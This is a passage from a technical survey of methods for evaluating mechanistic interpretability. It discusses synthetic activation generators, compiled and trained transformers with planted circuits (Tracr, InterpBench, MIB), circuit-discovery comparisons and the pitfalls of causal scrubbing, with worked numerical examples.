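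PC will therefore usually delete the edge between P and Z when it conditions on Q, and the edge between Q and Z when it conditions on P. The resulting graph links P to Q and leaves Z isolated, even though F accounts for half of Z's variance. If P and Q were exact copies, causal faithfulness would fail outright, and no amount of data would correct the error.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same double deletion in a chain X→Y→Z where X completely determines Y. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists such deterministic relations, path cancellation and XOR as ways faithfulness can fail.

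One possible remedy is to treat P and Q as a single variable with two components. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) notes that near-deterministic links should be expected between nearly indistinguishable parts of a vector, such as neighbouring points on a climate grid, and that faithfulness can fail within a vector while still holding between vectors. But if P and Q are distinct features that merely tend to fire together, combining them produces the merging error instead.

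### Adding a causal graph across layers

SynthSAEBench can't show how often these errors occur in practice, because it generates one activation vector at a time. The hierarchy and the 25 shared numbers determine which features fire together, but no feature in one layer produces a feature in the next. A minimal extension would have two layers:

a1 = D1·c1
c2 = ReLU(B·c1 − t)
a2 = a1 + D2·c2

Here c1 and c2 list the strengths of the features in each layer, D1 and D2 hold their directions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. B is the known causal graph, and the thresholds t keep most features inactive. The tester would train an SAE on each layer, match its latents to the true features, infer a graph over the latents and compare it with B. Running the same inference method on the true features would show how many of the errors come from the SAEs. The program would also have to let the tester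 change c1 and recompute everything after it.

This version gives the second layer the exact values of c1, but a real layer has to read them from a1. In SynthSAEBench, reading along one feature's direction would pick up interference of about 1 from the others, compared with a typical firing strength of 4 to 5. If the second layer used these readings, nearly every feature in the first layer would have some effect on the second layer. The tester would then have to decide how strong an effect must be to count as a true arrow.

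Some existing generators have part of this design. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song et al.) uses a generator with a known causal graph over concepts, but it covers a single layer, and the paper's theorem rules out superposition. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) simulates systems in which measured variables determine hidden factors, which determine further measured variables. These systems, some of which have layered graphs, come closer to a causal graph carried through a network. But they have 16 to 128 measured variables and only three to eight factors, so they have fewer factors than dimensions, whereas superposition involves more.

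Another option is to train a real network whose units are easier to identify. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. At each word, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block (the part that processes each word separately) can fire. The block's output is exactly the sum of those neurons' contributions, so the vectors that an SAE should recover are known. An SAE trained on one layer's output recovered them with an average cosine similarity of 0.465. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, reached 0.709.

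The sparse neurons are also easier to interpret. Given a description of what a neuron responds to, another language model predicted with 87% accuracy when it would fire, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. But training still determined how the sparse neurons affect one another, so their network has known variables but no known causal graph.

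## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

A tester can know the arrows of the causal graph as well as its variables by writing down the computation first and then building a network that carries it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. Later work instead trained networks to follow such programs, which gives more realistic weights but makes it less certain that the network's causal graph matches the program's.

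### A program compiled into weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose two kinds of instruction match the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Instructions that treat each position in the text separately become feed-forward blocks. Instructions that move information between positions become attention heads. This program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

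is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiled transformer alternates two attention layers with two feed-forward blocks. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first feed-forward block computes is_x, the second attention layer averages it, and the second feed-forward block does nothing. The circuit therefore runs from the letters through the first feed-forward block and the second attention layer to the output. The positions also feed into the second attention layer.

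This transformer is unlike any trained model. Most of its weights are zero, and its two idle layers add exactly zero to the residual stream, so a method could rule out those layers without any causal reasoning. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Every variable keeps its own dimension throughout the network, so there is no superposition. RASP also can't express a computation that makes a word somewhat more or less likely, which is what many circuits in language models do.

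Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by training a projection to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting model still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed number-sorting model also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original had stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, while the compressed model apparently stored it as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

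### Training a network to follow a program

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to contain a circuit chosen in advance. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs. GPT-4 helped write 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer built with the help of language models. The last transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit previously found in GPT-2.

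For each RASP program, a new transformer is created from the compiled one, with up to four attention heads per layer, which is more than the program needs. Each working component of the compiled transformer is assigned to a component in the same layer of the new one, with the heads chosen at random. The remaining components have no assigned role.

Training then relies on activation patching. Write Patch(N, b, s, V) for the output of network N on input b when component V takes the value it has on input s. The *interchange-intervention loss*, which earlier work by Geiger and others introduced, is

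Σ over b, s of Loss( Patch(program, b, s, V), Patch(network, b, s, V′) )

where V is a component of the program and V′ is its assigned counterpart in the network. Suppose b is "xacx", s is "axxa" and V is is_x. Patching gives the program the marks 0, 1, 1, 0, so its output becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network has to give the same output when V′ takes its value from "axxa".

This loss never patches the unassigned components, which can therefore go on affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 using three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. With numbers chosen here for illustration, let the output be A + B + C, where

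A = 3x
B = x + 1
C = 1 − x

A is the assigned component. The table shows the output on input 1, where the correct answer is 5, after patching in values from input 4.

| Patched | Output | Output it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 14 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| B and C together | 5 | 5 |

The network passes the first two tests, the only ones that the interchange loss and ordinary accuracy involve. But B and C both depend on x and affect the output. These tests miss them because their effects cancel, as those of the two routes did in the introduction's X, M, Y system.

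Gupta and colleagues therefore add a *strictness loss*:

Σ over b, s of Loss( correct output for b, Patch(network, b, s, W) )

where W is an unassigned component. Patching W should change nothing. In the example, the loss is positive for both B and C, and training pushes each of them towards a constant. A third term penalises wrong answers when nothing is patched.

The original version patches one unassigned component at a time. For the 69 models they added after their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues instead patch a random half of the unassigned components together, so that one cannot compensate when another fails. Patching a random half is better than patching all of them, which would always patch B and C together and miss the cancellation.

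### How well the planted circuits hold up

The main evaluation covers 16 of the RASP models and the GPT-2-style one. Training of the 16 RASP models continued until, on a validation set, the patched network always matched the patched program and patching an unassigned component never changed the answer. In separate measurements, the largest effect of any unassigned component was a change in 9% of outputs, in the model that follows the letter-counting program above. Models trained without the strictness loss often had unassigned components with large effects.

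Other interventions gave mixed results. Replacing a single unassigned component by its average output again changed almost nothing. But in a model that compares counts of opening and closing tokens, half of the unassigned components changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. The strictness loss allows this because a component that always adds 2 passes every patching test, yet setting it to zero can still change the model's output. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers widely consider setting activations to zero unreliable, but Gupta and colleagues also accept that the result may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true.

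They also replaced all the unassigned components with their averages at the same time. The 14 classification models kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The letter-counting model gave no answers within 0.05 of the correct fraction and only 84% within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. These losses may have occurred because replacing so many components can push a network into unusual states, or because these components were patched only one at a time during training.

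To check realism, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks. For the letter-counting program, they compared the distributions of one layer's weights using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The divergence from the ordinary model was 0.16 for the model with a planted circuit and 6.87 for the compiled model. They also ran a circuit-discovery method at a range of thresholds, removed the components it rejected, and measured accuracy. The accuracy curves of models with planted circuits had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of ordinary models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models. Models with planted circuits are therefore much more like ordinary trained transformers of the same size than compiled models are, but these tests don't show whether they resemble large language models.

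### Which discovery methods find the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding a circuit:

- *ACDC* works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and deletes it if the output changes by less than a threshold.
- *Subnetwork probing* uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. A second version learns which connections to keep.
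- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every connection at once, without doing the patching.
- *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) improves that estimate at a higher cost.

For a connection from component u to component v, the EAP estimate is

(change in u's output) × (slope of the final output with respect to v's input)

The slope describes only small changes, but patching can make a large one. Suppose a later layer computes min(a, 1) and patching lowers a from 3 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, but the slope at a = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG averages the slope at several points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 between a = 0 and a = 1 and zero between a = 1 and a = 3, so the exact average is 1/3 and the estimated drop is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct.

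The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Gupta and colleagues show the AUROCs only in a chart, but they tabulate how often ACDC's score on a randomly chosen task is higher than another method's, counting ties as half.

| ACDC compared with | ACDC scores higher | p-value |
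|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that researchers had found by hand, could not separate ACDC from subnetwork probing. The planted circuits do separate ACDC from the component version. Gupta and colleagues also call ACDC substantially better than the connection version, but 54% is close to an even split. (The small p-value beside it makes sense only if the test compared the methods task by task, although the paper names an unpaired test.)

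EAP's poor result may be partly due to the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to 100% on both measures. That would hurt any method that relies on a single gradient. This resembles the variance pattern in simulated causal graphs, where the way researchers generated the data affected which algorithm did best.

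### MIB: planted connections and behaviour side by side

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a larger benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, mostly on ordinary language models. Since nobody knows the true circuits of those models, they score a circuit by its behaviour. Let m be how strongly a model favours the right answer over the alternative. The behavioural faithfulness of a circuit is

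f = (m for the circuit − m with everything removed) / (m for the full model − m with everything removed)

They calculate f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections, then measure the average distance between f and 1. A distance of 0 means the circuits match the full model at every size.

They also trained one model with Gupta and colleagues' method so that they could score connections directly. The model's task is *indirect object identification* (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The first stage of the planted circuit finds the repeated name, the second passes it on, and the third raises the probability of the other names.

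The table shows the AUROC on that model and the behavioural distance on the same task in GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters). Unless noted otherwise, the EAP variants and exact patching take their replacement values from a contrasting prompt.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
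| EAP, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

EAP-IG does well on both kinds of score, but the two rankings of methods otherwise have little in common. Exact patching has the best behavioural score on GPT-2 but does worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many. Using too few examples would add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so noise alone can't explain a score of 0.28.

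Results from one small model are weak evidence for a ranking. Random scores should give 0.5 on average, but three random draws gave 0.44, so the gap between EAP and the weaker version of EAP-IG means little.

MIB later became the basis for a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. The competition scored circuits by their behavioural faithfulness, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that these methods identified the connections more accurately. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, scores faithfulness and the correctness of connections separately because the two need not agree.

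### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether behavioural faithfulness can at least be used to identify the better of two circuits of the same size. The tests cover ten InterpBench models and four tasks on pretrained language models, including IOI.

Each circuit has two scores. The first is a standard measure of faithfulness, which uses KL divergence to measure how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's on 100 prompts. The second is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's. On one task, the second score is instead the share of answers that are valid completions. A pair of circuits is *misranked* if the one with the higher faithfulness has the lower second score.

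Running a circuit on its own means replacing all activations outside it. Geng and colleagues used activations from other prompts as replacements for both scores, and also tried averages and zeros for the first. The table shows how often they found misranking among pairs of circuits from the same discovery method.

| Replacement in the faithfulness score | Language-model tasks | InterpBench tasks |
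|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

On the language-model tasks, when the replacement activations came from other prompts, the rate ranged from 13.2% for the connection version of subnetwork probing to 24.4% for EAP-IG. Both scores use the same kind of replacement in that setting, so they differ only in what they count and in the prompts. Many of the misranked pairs were also nearly tied. On average, the circuit with the higher faithfulness in a misranked pair matched about one to two percentage points fewer answers, and one point is one of the 100 test prompts.

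Some errors were much larger. Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a discovery method, by swapping components of the known circuit for others. On an InterpBench model that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, with zeros as replacements, an edited circuit scored above the planted one in 72% of comparisons, although it matched 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. This would be expected from the strictness loss, because unassigned components may add constants that the planted circuit needs, and zeros remove them.

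Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replacements, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's own activations outside the two circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of restored activations that put the better circuit first on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections was enough.

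The search tried up to 50 sets per pair, which gave it many chances to succeed, although each success also had to hold on new prompts. It would help to know how often the same search reverses pairs that were ranked correctly. Still, the result shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a small part of what surrounds them.

"Worse" here refers only to answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how far each circuit is from the model's actual mechanism.

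### Whether the planted circuit is the only right answer

If a method returns a circuit other than the planted one, the result may not be a mistake. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of some toy networks and found that several circuits could all meet the usual criteria.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". For each model, they ran ACDC three times each on common tokens, rare tokens, two groups in between and a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

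Connections that appeared only in one frequency group's circuits also helped with the other groups, even though the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, a core that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated ACDC runs on the same group also gave different circuits. Each run seems to have returned one of a set of interchangeable circuits, so a difference between two circuits was not evidence of a difference in mechanism.

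Planted circuits have an advantage over circuits that people found by hand, because training removed the alternatives. A component outside a planted circuit has almost no effect when patched on its own, so a method that includes it has probably made a real error. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, Gupta and colleagues found components outside the published IOI circuit with larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first feed-forward block changed 99.9% of the answers, but the published circuit omits that block because the original study did not examine it.

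The defence is weaker for connections. Both of Gupta and colleagues' losses patch whole components and measure only the final output, so they don't control which connections carry the information between components. When Geng and colleagues ran the planted circuits connection by connection, they had to keep every outgoing connection of each planted component to reproduce its behaviour. In one model, this increased the number of connections from the 30 listed to 587.

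With that larger budget, EAP-IG found circuits that matched the full model's answers better than the planted circuit did in nine of the ten InterpBench models, and equally well in the tenth. The margins were small because the planted circuits already matched at least 97% of answers. Still, if other circuits of the same size match the model better, the planted circuit can't be the only acceptable answer.

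These benchmarks seem trustworthy for components but less so for connections. A tester could report component errors and connection errors separately, and patch each supposedly false connection on its own before counting it as a mistake.

### Whether success on small circuits carries over

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and that each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components. They argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large ones.

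EAP's record casts doubt on that argument. It did badly on the benchmark's 16 models, but in MIB it came within 0.06 of a perfect behavioural score on IOI in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. If small gradients caused the failures, a method could fail on those models for a reason that matters less in others. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the MIB scores are behavioural.

Success on planted circuits does not reliably carry over to language models either. When the replacements came from other prompts or averages, misranking was about twice as common on the language-model tasks as on InterpBench. A researcher who tested behavioural faithfulness only on planted circuits would therefore have trusted it too much.

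InterpBench also leaves out the difficulties that matter most for methods based on recordings. Yin and colleagues ran their regression method on the 16 models and the IOI model. It averaged 3.16 errors per circuit (measured by SHD), compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP, and took a third as long as EAP-IG. For all three methods, most errors were missed connections.

That is impressive for a method that never intervenes, but the method had access to recordings of the components in the planted circuit and to the order of the layers. The strictness loss had also removed most of the influence that other components might have had on the output, including any influences that cancelled out. The test therefore shows that recordings can be enough when the assumptions roughly hold, but it provides little evidence about what happens when they don't.

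### A proposal: planting the violations too

The same training method could produce networks that deliberately break an assumption, though this is a proposal, not a published benchmark. For each network, the tester would have to decide what counts as part of the circuit, because the strictness loss would otherwise remove the violation.

**Cancelling routes.** Let each input contain two independent numbers, X and E, and let an early component read X. The program is

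M = 2X + E
D = −X
Y = bM + D

The output is Y = (2b − 1)X + bE. At b = 0.5, the two paths from X to Y cancel, so Y = 0.5E. Moving b away from 0.5 weakens the violation.

Ordinary training would probably find a shortcut that computes 0.5E without using X. The interchange loss rules this out. For example, an input with X = 1 and E = 4 gives M = 6 and Y = 2. Patching in M = 8 from an input with X = 3 and E = 2 changes the program's output to 4 − 1 = 3, whereas a network that took the shortcut would output 1.

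The strictness loss does no harm if both M and D have assigned components. If the tester left D out, patching it would change Y, so training would push it towards a constant, as it does with B and C in the 3x + 2 example. In the finished network, patching the component that reads X should change nothing, so a method that patches whole components would miss that component. ACDC patches connections separately and should find both routes.

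**A hidden component.** Let U, E1 and E2 be independent parts of the input, and let

A = cU + E1
B = cU + E2
Y = A + B

with A in an earlier layer than B. The tester trains the network with components assigned to U, A and B, then withholds the recordings of U from the method under test. A larger c makes the confounding stronger.

U must have an assigned component during training. Otherwise the strictness loss would rise whenever patching U's component changed Y, and training would shrink c towards zero. For the same reason, the existing InterpBench models contain few hidden causes of this kind. When U is withheld, Yin and colleagues' method should draw a false arrow from A to B as c grows. A method that intervenes should avoid this error, because patching A would leave B unchanged. Their comparison with EAP-IG might therefore give a different result in this setting.

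**A loop.** This case needs a recurrent network or a looped transformer. The program could be the introduction's feedback pair, with each variable updated from the other's previous value:

X(t + 1) = cY(t) + e1
Y(t + 1) = 0.5X(t) + e2

Here e1 and e2 come from the input and stay fixed while the network settles, and c sets the strength of the feedback. The method under test would have access only to the final state.

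Both losses need to change here, because if training patches a component on only one pass, the effect fades over later passes. With c = 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to a quarter of its size on each trip around the loop, and about a thousandth of it is left after ten passes. The strictness loss would then be close to zero even for an unassigned component that takes part in the loop, and the interchange loss would hardly test the assigned ones. Holding the patched value in place on every pass would solve both problems.

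The tester should check that any deliberate violation is still present after training, since Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting model kept its accuracy while its computation changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this in a related experiment. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Before running circuit discovery, they removed components to confirm that the two rules used different parts of the network. Six trained models met that condition, and their method detected the difference in all six. For a network with cancelling routes, the same check would be to hold M fixed, change X and see whether Y changes.

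## Causal scrubbing tested on synthetic graphs

Researchers often claim to know which components belong to a circuit and what each one computes. *Causal scrubbing* is a way to test such claims. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and in 2023 another group tried it on small graphs whose computations they had written.

### How causal scrubbing works

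The researcher draws a simplified graph of the computation and matches each node to a part of the network. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a network receives three numbers, and its parts A, B and C feed into a part D. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and D checks whether at least one of those two numbers is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter.

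If this is right, many activations are interchangeable. For the input (5, 6, 7), for example, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) should work equally well, because the first number is greater than 3 in both cases. C's activation can come from any input.

Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows at the same time. It starts at the output and works backwards. For each part, it picks a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, then does the same for whatever feeds into that part. If the hypothesis is true, the network should perform as well as before. The usual score is the *loss recovered*, where the loss measures how wrong the answers are:

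(loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss)

A score of 100% means scrubbing did no harm on average. The hypothesis that every detail of the input matters allows no replacements and gets 100% automatically, so a high score means more if the hypothesis is specific.

For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, a first hypothesis recovered 35% and a refined one 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later said he was unsure how to interpret such numbers. A middling score might mean that an explanation is mostly right but missing minor details, or that it is basically wrong.

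### Twenty-four orders of addition

Synthetic graphs can help with this because the tester knows how wrong each hypothesis is. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) began with a graph that adds four random digits in a fixed order, ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. The graph always gives the correct sum, so its mean squared error is 0. They wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of adding the digits, and scrubbed the graph under each.

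The true hypothesis kept the loss at 0. Swapping x0 and x1 also kept it at 0, since the swap leaves every partial sum the same. Other swaps raised the loss, which increased with the number of partial sums the hypothesis got wrong. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

The loss rises with the number of digits a hypothesis wrongly treats as irrelevant. Scrubbing replaces each of those digits with a random one, which gives an expected squared error of 16.5 for one digit, 33 for two, and 66 for all four, about the same as shuffling the labels. The graph's original answers are all correct, so any change scrubbing makes to the output adds to the loss.

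### A false hypothesis that recovers all the loss

Scheurer and colleagues then tested a graph that should add up a list of numbers but always adds an extra 2. The last number in the list is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the others are random digits. The loss is now the mean absolute error, which is 2.

The false hypothesis is that the graph ignores the last number. Scrubbing therefore replaces that number with the last number of a random input. If the other numbers add up to 10, there are four equally likely cases:

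| Last number | Replacement | Correct sum | Original output | Scrubbed output | Original error | Scrubbed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 11 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 2 | 2 |

Scrubbing corrects the answer in one case and doubles the error in another, so the average error is still 2. Shuffled labels give an error of 6, so the false hypothesis passes with a loss recovered of (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 100%.

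This result depends on the size of the graph's mistake. If the graph added nothing, scrubbing would raise the average absolute error from 0 to 1. If it added 1, the error would rise from 1 to 1.5. The cancellation is complete only when the graph adds 2 or more. The result also depends on the loss. When the graph adds 2, scrubbing would raise the mean squared error from 4 to 6 and show that the hypothesis is false.

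Their other example is less convincing than the one with the extra 2. The graph should return the XOR of two random bits but returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. The mean absolute error is 0.50 before scrubbing and 0.51 after, a difference they attribute to sampling. Squaring the errors wouldn't help here, because each one is 0 or 1. They count this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the original graph does no better than shuffled labels, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

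Scheurer and colleagues warn that cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly. But no language model can predict text perfectly, so even a good one has some loss, and scrubbing can always improve some of its predictions by luck.

### Cancellation across inputs and along paths

In the addition example, the last number has only one route to the output, and changing it from −1 to +1 always raises the output by 2. But the effects on the loss cancel across inputs, because the change brings some answers closer to the correct sum and takes others further away. In path cancellation, by contrast, the effects of two routes cancel on every input. Both kinds of cancellation hide a real dependence because the test measures only a total, either over inputs or over routes.

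Checking each input separately exposes cancellation across inputs, but exposing path cancellation requires changing one route without changing the other. Causal scrubbing can do this because it can use a different input for each route. To test the false hypothesis that X affects Y only through M in the introduction's X, M, Y system, scrubbing replaces X on the direct route and preserves M, so the two routes no longer cancel and Y changes. But if the hypothesis is that neither route matters, scrubbing takes the values on both routes from the same random input, and the effects of X still cancel.

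### Right about the answer, silent about the method

In the second failure, the hypothesis is too vague. Scheurer and colleagues built a graph that checks whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1, and proposed that it checks whether x0 is greater than x1. For digits from 1 to 9, the two checks always agree, so scrubbing gives an error of 0. The hypothesis correctly describes what the graph returns but not how the graph computes it. Similarly, the claim that part of a network sorts a list is compatible with any sorting algorithm.

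The two checks may also disagree on inputs that weren't tested. A reader pointed out in the comments on the post that they can differ when the numbers have opposite signs. For example, 2 is greater than −1, but 1/2 is not less than 1/(−1).

Another reader replied that a more detailed hypothesis can solve the problem, because scrubbing tests every step the hypothesis specifies. The addition test supports this. All 24 orders give the same total, but scrubbing penalised the wrong ones because each also specified the partial sums.

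### Comparing outputs instead of losses

Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at the loss on individual inputs. Readers suggested two ways of doing something similar without giving up a single score. One is to average the size of the change in each input's loss. The other is to compare the scrubbed output directly with the original output, ignoring the correct answer. Both repair the example with the extra 2:

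| Measure | If the hypothesis were true | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average loss | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of the change in each input's loss | 0 | 1 |
| Average size of the change in each input's output | 0 | 1 |

Comparing outputs is safer than comparing losses. Suppose the correct answer is the sum of the digits alone, but the graph also adds twice the last number. Its output is off by 2 whether that number is +1 or −1, so scrubbing leaves the loss on every input unchanged. But the output changes by 4 half the time, for an average change of 2.

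The reader who suggested comparing outputs proposed using KL divergence for networks that output probabilities. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would be an improvement but thought averaging could still cause cancellation. However, KL divergence is never negative, so differences can't cancel, and the average is zero only if the two outputs match on every tested input. Averaging can still make a rare but large difference look small.

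One reply was that the average loss is appropriate when the goal is to explain why a network performs well on average, because comparing outputs would unfairly penalize an explanation for leaving out random noise. The counterargument was that something harmless on average may matter on new inputs. The average loss seems reasonable for explaining average performance, but the claim that a graph ignores a number is about the graph's outputs.

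One of the method's developers described causal scrubbing as a way to derive a prediction from a hypothesis, and noted that false hypotheses can make true predictions. The developer suggested searching for the replacements that make the hypothesis look worst. In one version, an adversary adds detail to the hypothesis, which rules out some replacements. This fails on the example with the extra 2 because random swaps within any group of inputs turn +1 into −1 as often as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. A stricter version, suggested by another commenter, picks one replacement and uses it everywhere. Setting the last number to +1 in every input gives errors of 2 and 4, which average 3, so this version detects the false hypothesis.

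### Stricter tests since 2023

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. But Shlegeris wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that its circuits are not fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards, and tests them by replacing activations with their averages instead.

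Many researchers now compare outputs directly. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, calculate the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's output on each input, then average the results. They also replace activations separately for each connection. This is stricter than the common alternative, in which a component sends its true activation along all its connections if any of them belongs to the circuit.

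The average can still hide the worst cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined these cases for three published circuits. They paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations, mixing them more freely than earlier tests had. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, the KL divergence averaged 5.2 but reached 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. A circuit for completing a date range with a later year did much better. Its worst divergence was 5.3, and even in its ten worst cases its most likely answer matched the model's.

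*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) separates the prompts that the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Its results on indirect object identification (IOI) show that differences between a trained network and its circuit can cancel across inputs. In one test, GPT-2 Small had to choose between two names on 26,000 prompts and got 225 wrong. The published circuit repeated only 14% of those mistakes and answered the other 193 prompts correctly, but it got about 170 prompts wrong that GPT-2 Small had answered correctly. Because these differences nearly cancel, overall accuracy is almost the same (99.1% for GPT-2 Small and 99.2% for the circuit), even though the two disagree on about 360 prompts.

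Zhang and colleagues partly traced the causes of the missing mistakes. They extended the circuit by letting selected attention heads outside it work normally at certain words, using 63 combinations of head and word position. The extended circuit repeated 75% of GPT-2's mistakes, while its agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random extensions of similar structure repeated at most 41% of the mistakes. The object in the sentence again mattered. When the added heads received information about "snack" instead of the original object, 107 of the 137 newly repeated mistakes disappeared.

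The model's mistakes are often close calls that a small change can flip, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with correct answers that were equally close. This narrowed several gaps on multiple-choice science questions, but gaps remained in every IOI setting they tested. They recommend reporting agreement separately for right and wrong answers, and they consider matching the model's mistakes necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

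Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, test circuits with proofs instead of averages. They join a network to a copy of its proposed circuit and use verification software to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance anywhere in a continuous range of inputs. A second kind of proof covers a continuous range of replacement activations. Within these ranges, the proofs rule out large differences that an average could miss. But the experiments covered only vision models, and a guarantee for small changes around chosen images does not cover inputs further away.

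A proof about outputs also does not solve the problem of vague hypotheses. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that takes two input bits, x1 and x2, combines six components by XOR, and always outputs x2. One component copies x2. Two others compute x1 and x1 XOR x2, which also give x2 when combined. The single component and the pair each match the full network on every possible input, so comparing outputs cannot favour one circuit over the other.

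## Backup components and interactions in activation patching

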